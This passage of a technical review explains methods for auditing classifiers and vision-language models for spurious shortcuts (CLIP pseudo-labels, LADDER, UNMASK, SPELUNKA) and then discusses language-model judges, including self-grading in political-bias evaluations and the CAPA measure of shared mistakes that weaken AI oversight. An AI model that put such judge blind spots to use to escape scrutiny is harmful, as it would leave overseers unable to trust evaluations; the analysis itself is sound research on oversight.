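which removes the part of the image embedding that lies along the class names. A linear classifier trained on the remainder has lost its most direct information about the bird and has to lean on other things, such as the scenery. The images it misclassifies become the pseudo-minority of their class. A final classifier learns to predict these groups, with a correction for their unequal sizes, and then adds up its weights for the groups in each class.

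The table below gives worst-group accuracy for all four methods, with pseudo-labels before the slash and true labels after it. ViT-L is a large version of CLIP's image network, and ResNet-50 is a smaller one.

| Method | Image network | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for Robustness | ViT-L | 91.1 / 93.2 | 88.1 / 90.8 | – |
| Debiased prompt tuning | ViT-L | 86.5 / 87.4 | 88.4 / 88.9 | 93.8 / 92.8 |
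| TIE* | ViT-L | 61.6 / 78.8 | 82.0 / 84.6 | – |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | ResNet-50 | 84.3 / 86.8 | 91.1 / 91.5 | 90.8 / 91.3 |

Pseudo-labels appear to give better results than true labels on MetaShift, probably because the true-label figures for debiased prompt tuning come from group DRO, which weights the groups by a different rule.

The methods that train a classifier lose less than three points when they switch to pseudo-labels, but TIE* loses 17 on Waterbirds. In training, a wrong background label only gives one image the wrong weight, and the bird label is still correct. TIE* uses the background label to decide how to alter the image it is about to classify, so a wrong label can shift the image in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues attribute most of its failures to this. With ResNet-50, TIE* scored 34.1%, slightly worse than CLIP's 35.4% with no correction. The losses were smaller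 on their other datasets: about five points for skin lesions with colour patches, two for chest X-rays with gender as the attribute, and less than one for satellite images from different continents.

Prompt wording also had a large effect. In the standard template, replacing "water" and "land" with the vaguer "fluid" and "ground" lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 54.0%, and using the vague words without the template gave 45.9%. Averaging several specific terms, such as "lake" and "river" for water, gave 65.3%. A developer with no labelled backgrounds cannot tell which of these prompts is best. When Lu and colleagues instead used labels from a small network trained on 1,000 images with known backgrounds, they nearly matched the result with true labels.

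### Training needs less accurate labels than an audit does

The groups that worked well for Zhu and colleagues were not very accurate. On the Waterbirds training images, their biased classifier identified 80.4% of the worst group, which corresponds to 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land. But only 44.3% of the images it flagged belonged to that group, so it also flagged nearly 60 images from outside it. They also added noise by giving a randomly chosen share of the training images random group labels within their classes. Worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as the share was below 10%.

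That is more noise than it sounds. Suppose the Waterbirds background labels start out perfect and 10% of the images get random ones. About half of those will be right by luck, so 5% of all the labels will be wrong. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water will then be labelled "waterbirds on land". That group keeps about 53 of its 56 real members, so about half of its images will be mislabelled.

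Retraining can tolerate these labeling errors. If the four groups get equal weight, each accounts for a quarter of the total. The real waterbirds on land make up half of their group, so they carry about 12.5% of the training weight, up from 1.2%. This roughly tenfold increase in the weight of the counterexamples is most of what the method needs.

An audit with the same labels would greatly overestimate the target model's accuracy on waterbirds on land. Suppose the target is right on 95% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land, and the auditor labels 95% of both backgrounds correctly, with errors unrelated to the target's. The developer would then measure about 77% accuracy on the mixed group of images that the auditor labels as waterbirds on land. To bring the estimate within two points of the true 60%, the auditor could mislabel only about 3 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water.

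The trouble is that the group is rare. On the Waterbirds test set, which has as many waterbirds on land as on water, the same auditor would give an estimate of about 62%. But a new collection of photographs for an audit will usually have few waterbirds on land, and even a low error rate on the common group can produce enough mislabeled photographs to outnumber them. Jiang and colleagues report that CLIP's background labels are 72.0% accurate on the worst group, which is far too low for this purpose. The figure alone is not enough to tell which group that is, but if it were waterbirds on water, CLIP would label the backgrounds of nearly 300 of them "land", alongside at most 56 real cases.

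The worst-group accuracies in the table of the four methods do not have this problem, because they were all computed with true attribute labels. The pseudo-labels affected only the training.

Faces give a more realistic picture of an auditor's mistakes, because its errors on them are not random. *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification* (Zhang and Chunara, 2024) used CLIP, GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT to group faces by gender, age and race. It compared the groups with the datasets' own annotations using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The index ranged from 0.45, for CLIP on age, to 0.96, for LLaVA-NeXT on gender in CelebA. For two groups of equal size with evenly spread errors, those values would correspond to accuracies of about 84% and 99%.

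Zhang and Chunara then retrained classifiers, drawing images more often from pseudo-groups with a high average loss. For blond hair in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 55.2% to between 86.7% and 88.1%, depending on the VLM. A gender classifier's accuracy on its worst age group rose from 86.4% to about 91%, even though the age pseudo-groups were poorly labelled. A race classifier gained at most 0.6 points across genders, which is within the variation between runs. Correcting the mislabelled faces until the groups matched the annotations made little further difference.

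The blond men whom the VLMs labelled as men had an average training loss of 1.23 under the original classifier, while those labelled as women had an average loss of 0.0003. The classifier already did almost perfectly on the men that the VLMs missed, so leaving them out did not hurt retraining. But an audit using these labels would underestimate accuracy for blond men, because the men left in the group are the difficult ones. As in the earlier worked example, the auditor's errors fall on images that the target gets right.

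The bias can also make the classifier look better on a group than it is. When the classifier's task was gender, people over 35 whom the VLM labelled as younger had an average loss of 0.203, compared with 0.128 for the other over-35s. An audit using the VLM's labels would therefore leave some of the harder faces out of the older group. A developer without true labels would not know which of these cases applied.

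Setlur and colleagues ran one audit without true labels, using GPT-4V to label chest drains in 2,400 chest X-rays because no public labels existed. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can learn to spot the drain instead of the illness. A classifier with ordinary training was 76.1% accurate on average but only 51.8% accurate on the worst of the groups formed using GPT-4V's labels. The researchers take this gap as evidence that GPT-4V can detect the drains.

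The accuracy gap between the groups justifies a closer look, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4V identified the drains. Labels that partly followed how ill the patient looked, or how clear the scan was, could also produce groups with very different accuracies. Retraining raised the worst-group accuracy to 68.6%, but GPT-4V defined the groups for that measurement too. A radiologist's labels for a few hundred of the images would have made both numbers far more informative.

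### Do larger models help?

There is some evidence that these problems shrink as VLMs grow, at least for labelling attributes. Setlur and colleagues compared CLIP models of several sizes, and language models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank for the spurious attribute but not for the class.

A much larger study supports the pessimistic half of that result. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested the zero-shot accuracy of 194 public VLMs from 16 families, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, on three datasets. They used ImageNet, which has 1,000 everyday classes, to measure general ability. CelebA has one spurious attribute, gender. UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars, has two spurious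 attributes, the background and a nearby object. Its creators pasted each car onto a city or country background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow.

The first two rows of the table give rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The last row comes from 26 comparisons between models that differ only in size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
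|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Models varied widely around the UrbanCars average. Larger models did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as the model grew. So a developer can't count on a larger model to do better, though size didn't reliably hurt either. General ability was also a poor guide. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

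Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at exploiting context. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but at only 0.16 when neither did. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was about the same in both cases.

Careful selection of training data may also matter. Models trained on one filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues credit the filtering alone, which seems too strong because the averages cover whichever models used each collection, and those models may differ in other ways.

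The exact correlations depend somewhat on the prompts. With a different set of 80 templates, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy was 0.19 instead of 0.05. The study also excludes proprietary models and models with more than 3.6 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest VLMs that a developer could now use as an auditor.

It also tests how well VLMs recognise the class, whereas an auditor has to recognise the attribute. The two tasks may still be similar, because an auditor that labels the background of an UrbanCars image has to ignore the car and the cow, just as a car classifier has to ignore the background and the cow. If larger models rely more on context, it could mislead them as auditors too, though Sarridis and colleagues did not test that.

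## Can language models find shortcuts that nobody has thought of?

In the audits described so far, someone must name the spurious attribute before the auditor can label it, so a developer who has never thought about bamboo will not write a prompt about it. Several research groups have tried to automate the naming. They usually describe the target model's errors in words, ask a language model what the errors have in common, and test each proposed attribute on data.

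*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) presents Bias-to-Text, an early version of this approach that does not use a language model. It runs a captioning network on the images that the target misclassifies. A keyword extractor picks up to 20 words or short phrases from the captions. CLIP then scores each keyword by how much closer it lies to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scores highly because many of the misclassified ones have bamboo behind them.

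A keyword alone is too ambiguous to be a claim about the target, though. "Bamboo" might stand for forests in general, the colour green or the vertical stripes of the stems, and each would need a different test.

### From keywords to hypotheses

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use a language model to turn descriptions into hypotheses. They start from the target's internal representation. On the training images, they fit a linear map that converts the target's representation of an image into the embedding that CLIP gives the same image. For each class, they then compute

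Δ = (average converted embedding of correctly classified images) − (average for misclassified images)

and search a large collection of sentences for those whose CLIP embeddings have the highest dot product with Δ. They keep 200 sentences for ordinary photographs and 100 for medical images. The photograph sentences are captions written by BLIP, a captioning network. For waterbirds, the search returned captions about gulls on docks, with boats or the ocean in view. For landbirds, it returned one bamboo forest after another.

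GPT-4o receives these sentences and a line about the task, but no images. Ghosh and colleagues tell it in the prompt that the sentences describe features present in correctly classified images but missing from misclassified ones. They ask for a list of hypotheses about what the target is biased toward, with five test sentences for each. They keep words like "water", "tube" and "background" out of their own part of the prompt to avoid giving the answer away.

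To test a hypothesis, LADDER averages the embeddings of its five test sentences and takes the dot product of this average with the converted embedding of every image in the class. Images that score below a threshold count as lacking the attribute. They form an "error slice" if the target's error rate on them exceeds its rate for the whole class by at least 10%.

The target model correctly classified 97.3% of the waterbirds that LADDER labelled as flying and 68.6% of the others. In chest X-rays, it recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs when LADDER found a chest drain and 31% when LADDER found none.

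### How much does a raised error rate prove?

A gap of that kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because LADDER chooses sentences that separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones. Let t be the embedding of a sentence. An image's score is the dot product of its converted embedding with t, so the average score of the correctly classified images exceeds that of the misclassified images by exactly Δ · t, which is the quantity LADDER maximises when it retrieves sentences. The language model writes new sentences for the test, so the match is not exact, but sentences on the same theme will have similar embeddings. Low-scoring images will therefore tend to be ones the target misclassifies, whether or not the attribute in the sentence contributes to the errors.

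The scores also come from the target's representation of each X-ray. If the target misses a collapsed lung, its representation of that X-ray may resemble that of a healthy one. Many of the retrieved sentences mention a collapsed lung and a drain together, so the X-ray could easily get a low score for "drain" even when a drain is plainly visible. This may have affected the results. Ghosh and colleagues report the target's performance on patients without drains as 60.3% using separate drain labels, compared with 31% using LADDER's. The two figures may not come from the same images, so the comparison is rough.

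The flying waterbirds are hard to interpret for the same reason. Flight might be a legitimate cue for classifying the birds, for instance because it shows the shape of the wings. Or the test sentences might describe birds flying over the sea, so that the score partly measures water. Someone would have to look at the images to find out.

Ghosh and colleagues compare LADDER with two earlier systems. Domino clusters images in CLIP's embedding space, taking the target's errors into account, and then looks for words to describe each group. Facts first trains a model to rely even more heavily on its shortcuts and then clusters. The comparison uses Precision@10, which matches each known error group with the closest proposed group and counts how many of the proposed group's ten top-ranked images belong to the known one. LADDER scored higher than both, and by about 50% on medical images.

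Precision@10 includes credit for finding known groups but no penalty for false alarms. A system that proposed the right group along with 50 wrong ones would score as well as one that proposed only the right group. The second system is much more useful to a developer who has to investigate every proposal.

Retraining with LADDER's labels also raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.1% to 91.4%, compared with 88.2% for a standard method that uses true group labels. But retraining can work even when many labels are wrong, as the results with CLIP's pseudo-labels showed, so the improvement is only weak evidence that each hypothesis is correct.

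### Writing the hypothesis as code

Text allows a stricter procedure, because a short program can check many of its properties without a neural network. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each suspected pattern as a single line of Python that returns true or false for any example. They audit BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that researchers often train as classifiers. The main task is again MNLI, which labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or is neutral.

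GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five patterns per batch, which produced 625 proposals. Qwen3-32B, a language model from another developer, checks whether each pattern's code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that fails. Removing duplicates and patterns with broken code left 172 patterns. Unlike LADDER, this search does not use the target's errors, so it can also propose shortcuts for a target that makes no errors on the available data.

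UNMASK next tests whether each pattern occurs with each label more often than chance would explain, using 70% of the examples. With 172 patterns and three labels, there are 516 combinations, and about 26 could pass an ordinary 5% test by luck even if none of the associations were real. UNMASK therefore corrects for the number of tests and requires each surviving pattern to pass again on the other 30% of the examples. It keeps the ten that rank highest on a mixture of strength, frequency and precision.

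One of the ten is a negation word in the second sentence, which has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction. Such words occur in 31.6% of the contradictions, and the odds ratio implies that they occur in about 14% of the other pairs, so people evidently use negation more often when they write contradictions.

To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern found in the data, UNMASK has GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without being told the intended answer, and UNMASK rejects the rewrite if that label differs from the intended one. UNMASK then measures how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern changes. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as exploited if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average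 and the fall is statistically significant.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's examples | Change after removal (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Negation word in second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
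| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradicts | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. The last row has the strongest association in the data, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance. They are right about the principle, but this row is a poor example of it. The average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 for negation words, which they count as exploited, but they had only 27 rewritten examples for this pattern, compared with 421 for negation. They calculate that a test on so few examples had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

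### What can go wrong with the rewrites?

The rewrites have to keep the correct label, or the classifier will be right to change its answer. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the label. For MNLI the figure was 45 out of 50, and the failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". Even so, if one rewrite in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and BERT classified every rewrite correctly, its probability for "contradiction" would fall by as much as 10 points with no shortcut involved. The measured falls for the contradiction patterns were 6.7 to 10.1 points.

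Two other results make this explanation less likely. First, when RoBERTa was given the same rewrites, its probabilities moved by less than 3 points for three patterns. RoBERTa is more accurate than BERT on this task, so real changes in meaning should have affected it at least as much. Second, in reviews labelled positive or negative, UNMASK found strong associations with words like "excellent" and "awful", but removing them barely changed BERT's output, and none of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test counted as exploited. Rewriting therefore does not by itself make a classifier less confident. The film reviews are a fairly easy test, since they average 231 words and contain plenty of other clues when an adjective is removed, but the result also held for sentences averaging 19 words.

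A rewrite also tends to remove several patterns at once. In one example about pagodas in Nepal, the second sentence denies that Hindu or Buddhist temples there can be pagodas because "no one knows this construction style". The accepted rewrite says that the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown", which removed four of the ten patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each measured effect as an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

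The same example shows that a pattern's name may not match what its code checks. The code for "negation words in hypothesis" lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the pattern as removed from a sentence that still contains a negation. Another pattern is named "contradictory absolute terms", but its code returns true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere". In the film reviews, UNMASK reported that "favorite" in a negative context goes with positive reviews, but the code tests for a negative context by looking for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, including inside "know" and "another". Nearly any review of normal length will pass this test, so the finding amounts to people using "favorite" about films they like.

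Qwen3-32B had approved all of this code. But anyone who can read Python can see exactly what it tests, which is a big advantage over a CLIP score. Code is also more consistent than a language model doing the same job. Ravuru and Srivastava had three language models check texts for ten simple features, such as a keyword or more than two commas, and compared their answers with a program's. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 93.9% of the time, and the weakest model 79.3%. On conditions that combined two checks or included a "not", the weakest model's agreement fell to 58.2%.

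As a baseline, Ravuru and Srivastava took the single words most associated with toxic comments in CivilComments and applied the same statistical tests to them. Retraining BERT's final layer with groups based on these words gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.2%, compared with 71.8% for UNMASK's patterns and 59.0% for ordinary training. Before the tests, the top ten words were all insults. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups that human annotators had labelled, missing only "male" and "female". With a different retraining method, however, the word list did better than UNMASK's patterns, at 69.3% against 66.0%. The quality of the discoveries was the same in both comparisons, so accuracy after retraining is a doubtful way to measure it.

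### Searching without right answers

A vision-language model that ranks photographs for the query "good person" has no errors to describe, because its ranking cannot be right or wrong in the ordinary sense. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for unexpected associations in such rankings.

Parent and colleagues take up to 2,000 images of one kind, such as faces or televisions, and caption them with BLIP. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from each caption, and a clustering step merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". The vision-language model under audit then ranks the images for a query. SPELUNKA compares how often each extracted term appears in the captions of the top-ranked images with how often it appears in all the captions. Parent and colleagues generally report differences of at least 5 percentage points whose 95% confidence interval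 excludes zero.

When researchers used a VLM called AIMv2 to search a collection of faces for "person", the term "Asian woman" was 18.7 points more common among the top results than overall, "Asian man" 16.9 points and "smiling" 12.3 points. When they repeated the search on a second collection, 14 of the 15 differences had the same direction, although some almost vanished. The difference for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4. The replication makes it unlikely that the differences are peculiar to one set of photographs. It does not test the captions, because any systematic error in BLIP's captions probably appears in both collections.

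In a test with a planted cue, Parent and colleagues turned half of the television images grey and used CLIP to search them for "expensive". SPELUNKA ranked "black-and-white" as the most biased term. None of the top 20 images was grey, which would happen about one time in a million if colour made no difference. After they removed the black-and-white direction from the query's embedding, grey images appeared about as often as they should.

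Their test on Waterbirds is much less convincing. SPELUNKA extracted terms like "water", "ocean" and "trees" from the test images, and Parent and colleagues present this as recovering the known shortcut. But frequent mentions of trees show only that many of the pictures contain trees. Demonstrating a shortcut would require evidence that some model's behaviour depends on such features.

They also measure how well the discovered terms predict which images a VLM will rank in the top 5%. They use AUROC, the probability that the prediction places a randomly chosen top image above a randomly chosen image from the rest, so guessing scores 0.5. With 16 terms, SPELUNKA averaged 0.93. It also scored 0.93 on jewellery, where the best of four methods adapted from earlier work scored 0.80. With only two terms, it scored 0.56 on jewellery, and three of the four other methods did better. The comparison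 has no baseline with 16 randomly chosen terms from the same captions. Random terms might do quite well, because CLIP produces both the ranking and the similarities used to predict it.

### Shortcuts that never get a name

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals by a metal token shows how these methods can miss a shortcut. For X-rays, LADDER searches a collection of radiology reports. Radiologists write about the patient and have little reason to mention a token in the corner of the scan, so the collection may contain no sentence about it.

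LADDER would still return 100 sentences, because it always takes the best matches, however poor. If the hospital that uses the token has sicker patients, the best matches might describe fluid or drains. GPT-4o would turn them into a sensible medical hypothesis, which might pass the test because it points in roughly the right direction. The audit would then have missed the real shortcut and reported a false one, so the developer would fix the wrong thing.

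Captions have similar gaps. Parent and colleagues prove a simple formula for the effect of caption errors. Suppose the captioner mentions an object in a share α of the images that contain it and in a share β of those that do not. Then, on average,

measured difference = (α − β) × true difference

If a captioner mentions a wall socket in only 5% of the pictures that show one, and never mentions one that isn't there, a true difference of 40 percentage points will appear as 2 points in the captions, and SPELUNKA will not report it. SPELUNKA can lose rare objects even earlier, because it drops terms that occur fewer than ten times.

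Captioners learn from people's descriptions of other people, which also leave things out. If Asian faces are over-represented by more than 30 points in AIMv2's top results, other faces must be under-represented by the same amount. Yet none of the 15 differences that Parent and colleagues compare across collections mentions any other racial group, probably because BLIP often writes "Asian woman" but just "woman" for many other women.

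Changing the captioner made little difference to LADDER's results on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was between 91.4% and 91.8% with three small captioners and 93.1% with GPT-4o. But water and forest fill much of the picture, so almost any captioner will mention them. The source of the text mattered more for X-rays, where real radiology reports led to better results than reports that specialised networks wrote from the images.

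Blur, compression and faint scanner noise are harder still, because captions rarely describe picture quality. The grey televisions were an easier case because "black-and-white" is a common phrase. Recorded data about how an image was made can sometimes fill the gap. When Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model the records attached to mammograms instead of captions, it proposed that their cancer classifier depended on the patient's age and on how the file encodes brightness. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients over 70 and the rest, and by 10 points between the two encodings. These tests used the recorded values without needing a network to predict which images had the attribute, but they work only for properties that somebody recorded.

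A shortcut can also appear in the descriptions without the language model proposing it. LADDER prompts GPT-4o for its top hypotheses, so the model may pass over an odd word that recurs in 200 captions in favor of explanations that sound more reasonable. UNMASK is less likely to miss such a word, because testing a line of code takes almost no computation and it can try hundreds of unlikely guesses. However, Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot test for topic or writing style, because no simple expression captures them. On one set of chatbot answers, none of 95 proposed patterns distinguished the answers that people preferred from those they rejected. The researchers say they cannot tell whether no such pattern exists or whether their code could not express it.

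### Objects that are not there

Captioning networks sometimes list objects that are absent from a picture because those objects usually appear in similar scenes. The caption for a picture of a gull by a harbour might include a boat when there is none. If the target relies on water, it will do well on these pictures, and the audit will show that it does better on waterbirds "with boats". LADDER did list boats among its findings for Waterbirds. That finding may reflect real boats that the target uses, real boats that merely appear near water, or phrases that CLIP associates with the sea.

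Parent and colleagues argue that a biased captioner cannot reverse the direction of a finding. This follows from their formula as long as α is greater than β, that is, if the captioner mentions an object more often when it is present than when it is absent. But they assume that α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the whole collection. This assumption fails if the captioner invents lamps mainly in living rooms and the query favours living rooms.

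Suppose that half of the television pictures in a collection show living rooms, half show shops, and 20% of each contain a lamp. The captioner mentions 80% of the real lamps. It also invents a lamp in 30% of the living rooms that have none, but never in a shop. "Lamp" then appears in the captions of 40% of the living rooms (16% real and 24% invented) and 16% of the shops, for 28% overall. If 90% of the top-ranked pictures show living rooms, "lamp" appears in 37.6% of their captions. SPELUNKA would measure a difference of almost 10 points, twice its usual threshold, when the true difference is zero. With 200 top-ranked pictures, the result would also be statistically significant.

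The captioner in this example is better than chance in both kinds of room. Using more images would only make the false result look more certain. A different captioner might help, unless it has learned the same tendency.

Parent and colleagues compared caption labels with true labels and found that the frequencies matched closely, for instance for rings and bracelets in the jewellery pictures. This is reassuring about α for the main subject of a photograph, but less informative about background objects such as lamps, and spurious attributes tend to be in the background. The frequencies can also match despite errors, because an invented object in one image cancels an omitted one in another.

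UNMASK avoids this problem because whether a sentence contains the word "never" does not depend on a network's predictions. But its statistics can still turn up patterns of little use. In the chatbot data, UNMASK found that people preferred answers containing the names of the Harry Potter houses, with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to the topics that happened to be in the data.

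### Were the shortcuts really unknown?

Most of the evidence for these systems comes from shortcuts that researchers already knew about. Papers had already described water backgrounds, chest drains, shared words and negation, and language models train on much of the internet. GPT-4o may have read about negation in MNLI before Ravuru and Srivastava asked it for patterns. They count it in UNMASK's favour that it found the known shortcuts without help. This is a reasonable check on the pipeline, but it cannot show how often the system would find a shortcut that no paper has described. Keeping "water" out of LADDER's prompt does not solve the problem, because the language model could still recognise a famous dataset from captions full of gulls and bamboo. Ghosh and colleagues' synthetic test is less open to this objection. They trained a classifier on images where one class always had a yellow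 box to the left of a red one, and LADDER identified the arrangement. However, the captions stated where the boxes were, so the language model only had to notice the pattern in the text.

A few patterns may be real discoveries. In CivilComments, UNMASK found three that the annotators' categories did not cover: frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". Removing the insults had the largest effect of all, lowering BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 66.8 points. It is odd to call this pattern spurious, because insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic. If the rewritten comments are still toxic, BERT depends too heavily on a few rude words. But someone has to judge whether that dependence is a fault, because it can't be determined from the statistics.

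All three groups leave some of this work to people. Ghosh and colleagues want experts such as clinicians to confirm each bias before anyone retrains the classifier, and admit that this makes the outcome more subjective. Parent and colleagues say that SPELUNKA does not assess whether an association is harmful. The reviewer for UNMASK judged the rewrites but did not assess whether the ten patterns would help someone understand or repair a classifier. Testing this would take a different experiment, in which only some developers receive the auditor's list and all of them try to predict where the target will fail.

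## What biases do language-model judges bring to an audit?

Some unwanted properties are hard to detect with a line of code or by looking for a word in a caption. An answer about immigration can favour one party by what it leaves out, and an explanation of why a bird is a waterbird can rely on the sea without naming it. In such cases developers use a language-model judge, which can apply a definition written in ordinary language.

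The developer first writes a rubric that defines the property being audited and describes what earns a high or low score. The target model then answers prompts chosen to bring out that property. The judge receives the rubric, a prompt and the target's answer, and returns a score, often with a short justification. Finally, the developer averages the scores or counts the answers that pass. Over thousands of answers, random variation in the judge's scores largely averages out, but any consistent bias remains.

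### Political slant, graded by the developer's own model

Developers follow these steps when they measure political slant, and they have a stake in the result. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes a US executive order demanding that chatbots be free from political bias if their makers do business with the government.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, is a model that reasons before it answers. It checked answers for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The two GPT-5 models tested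 scored about 30% lower than the older GPT-4o and o3.

GPT-5 thinking was both the judge and one of the four models it judged. OpenAI checked the judge against reference answers written to illustrate the company's own standards, but the post gives no figure for how often the judge agreed with people or with another model. Even the reference answers did not get a bias score of zero. OpenAI attributes this to a strict rubric, though it could also mean that the judge finds bias where there is none.

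Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same request from opposite political sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. On the first criterion, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

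Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged its own answers, but Anthropic published more checks. On a sample of the prompts, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 about even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time.

Chance could account for much of the 92% agreement between the judges, because most pairs pass. If each judge passed 90% of pairs at random, which is roughly the average of the six published scores, the two would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The observed agreement is a little over halfway from 82% to 100%. Agreement also doesn't show that the judges are correct, since two models trained on much of the same text could agree because they apply similar standards of balance. Anthropic doesn't report how often the judge agrees with people.

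Claude ranked two competitors above itself, which is evidence against crude favouritism, but a subtler bias is harder to rule out. Anthropic trains Claude to discuss politics objectively, among other traits, and the rubric measures much the same thing. If that training gave Claude a slightly skewed idea of balance, Claude would probably apply the same idea when grading.

The two judges also applied the rubric differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that their even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was pleasant and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked, or in which one side received a clearly better argument. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's interpretation seems closer to what most people would want, but Llama 4's low score depends partly on the choice of judge.

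Human readers may notice a slant. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. This does not contradict the high scores, because the study used different models and questions. A model could also write equally good essays for both parties but still lean to one side when a user asks a plain question.

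### A measure of shared mistakes

A developer could avoid the most obvious conflict by choosing a judge that is not among the models under test. This only helps if the judge does not share the target's mistakes, so measuring how often the two models make the same mistakes is useful.

Raw agreement is a poor measure because much of it can be due to chance, as with the political judges. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this by taking the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, subtracting the share expected by chance, and dividing by the largest possible excess over chance.

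*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts this into CAPA, a measure for multiple-choice questions. CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same, and it uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their top choices.

Let p₁(o) and p₂(o) be the probabilities that the two models give to option o. If each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, the chance that both picked the same option would be the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over the options. The average of this sum over all questions is the observed agreement, c_obs.

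The chance level, c_exp, comes from two imaginary models with the same accuracy but unrelated errors. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the real models give to the correct option. The imaginary models both pick the correct option with probability a₁a₂. With n options, each spreads its remaining probability evenly over the n − 1 wrong ones, so both pick a given wrong option with probability (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)². There are n − 1 such options, so

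c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree only as much as chance predicts, and it approaches 1 when they always give the same answer with full confidence.

Suppose a judge and a target each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and always assign probability 1 to the option they choose. They are both right on 75 questions and both wrong on 15, and they choose the same wrong answer on 12 of those 15. Then c_obs is 0.87, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, and CAPA is 0.217/0.347, or about 0.63. If their wrong answers differed on all 15, CAPA would fall to 0.28. Error consistency would be 0.69 in both cases, although the judge whose wrong answers differ from the target's is much more likely to detect the target's mistakes.

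The probabilities matter when models are unsure. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions of two options each. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question. Both models would choose the first option each time, so error consistency is a perfect 1. But c_obs is 0.61 and c_exp is 0.505, which makes CAPA 0.21.

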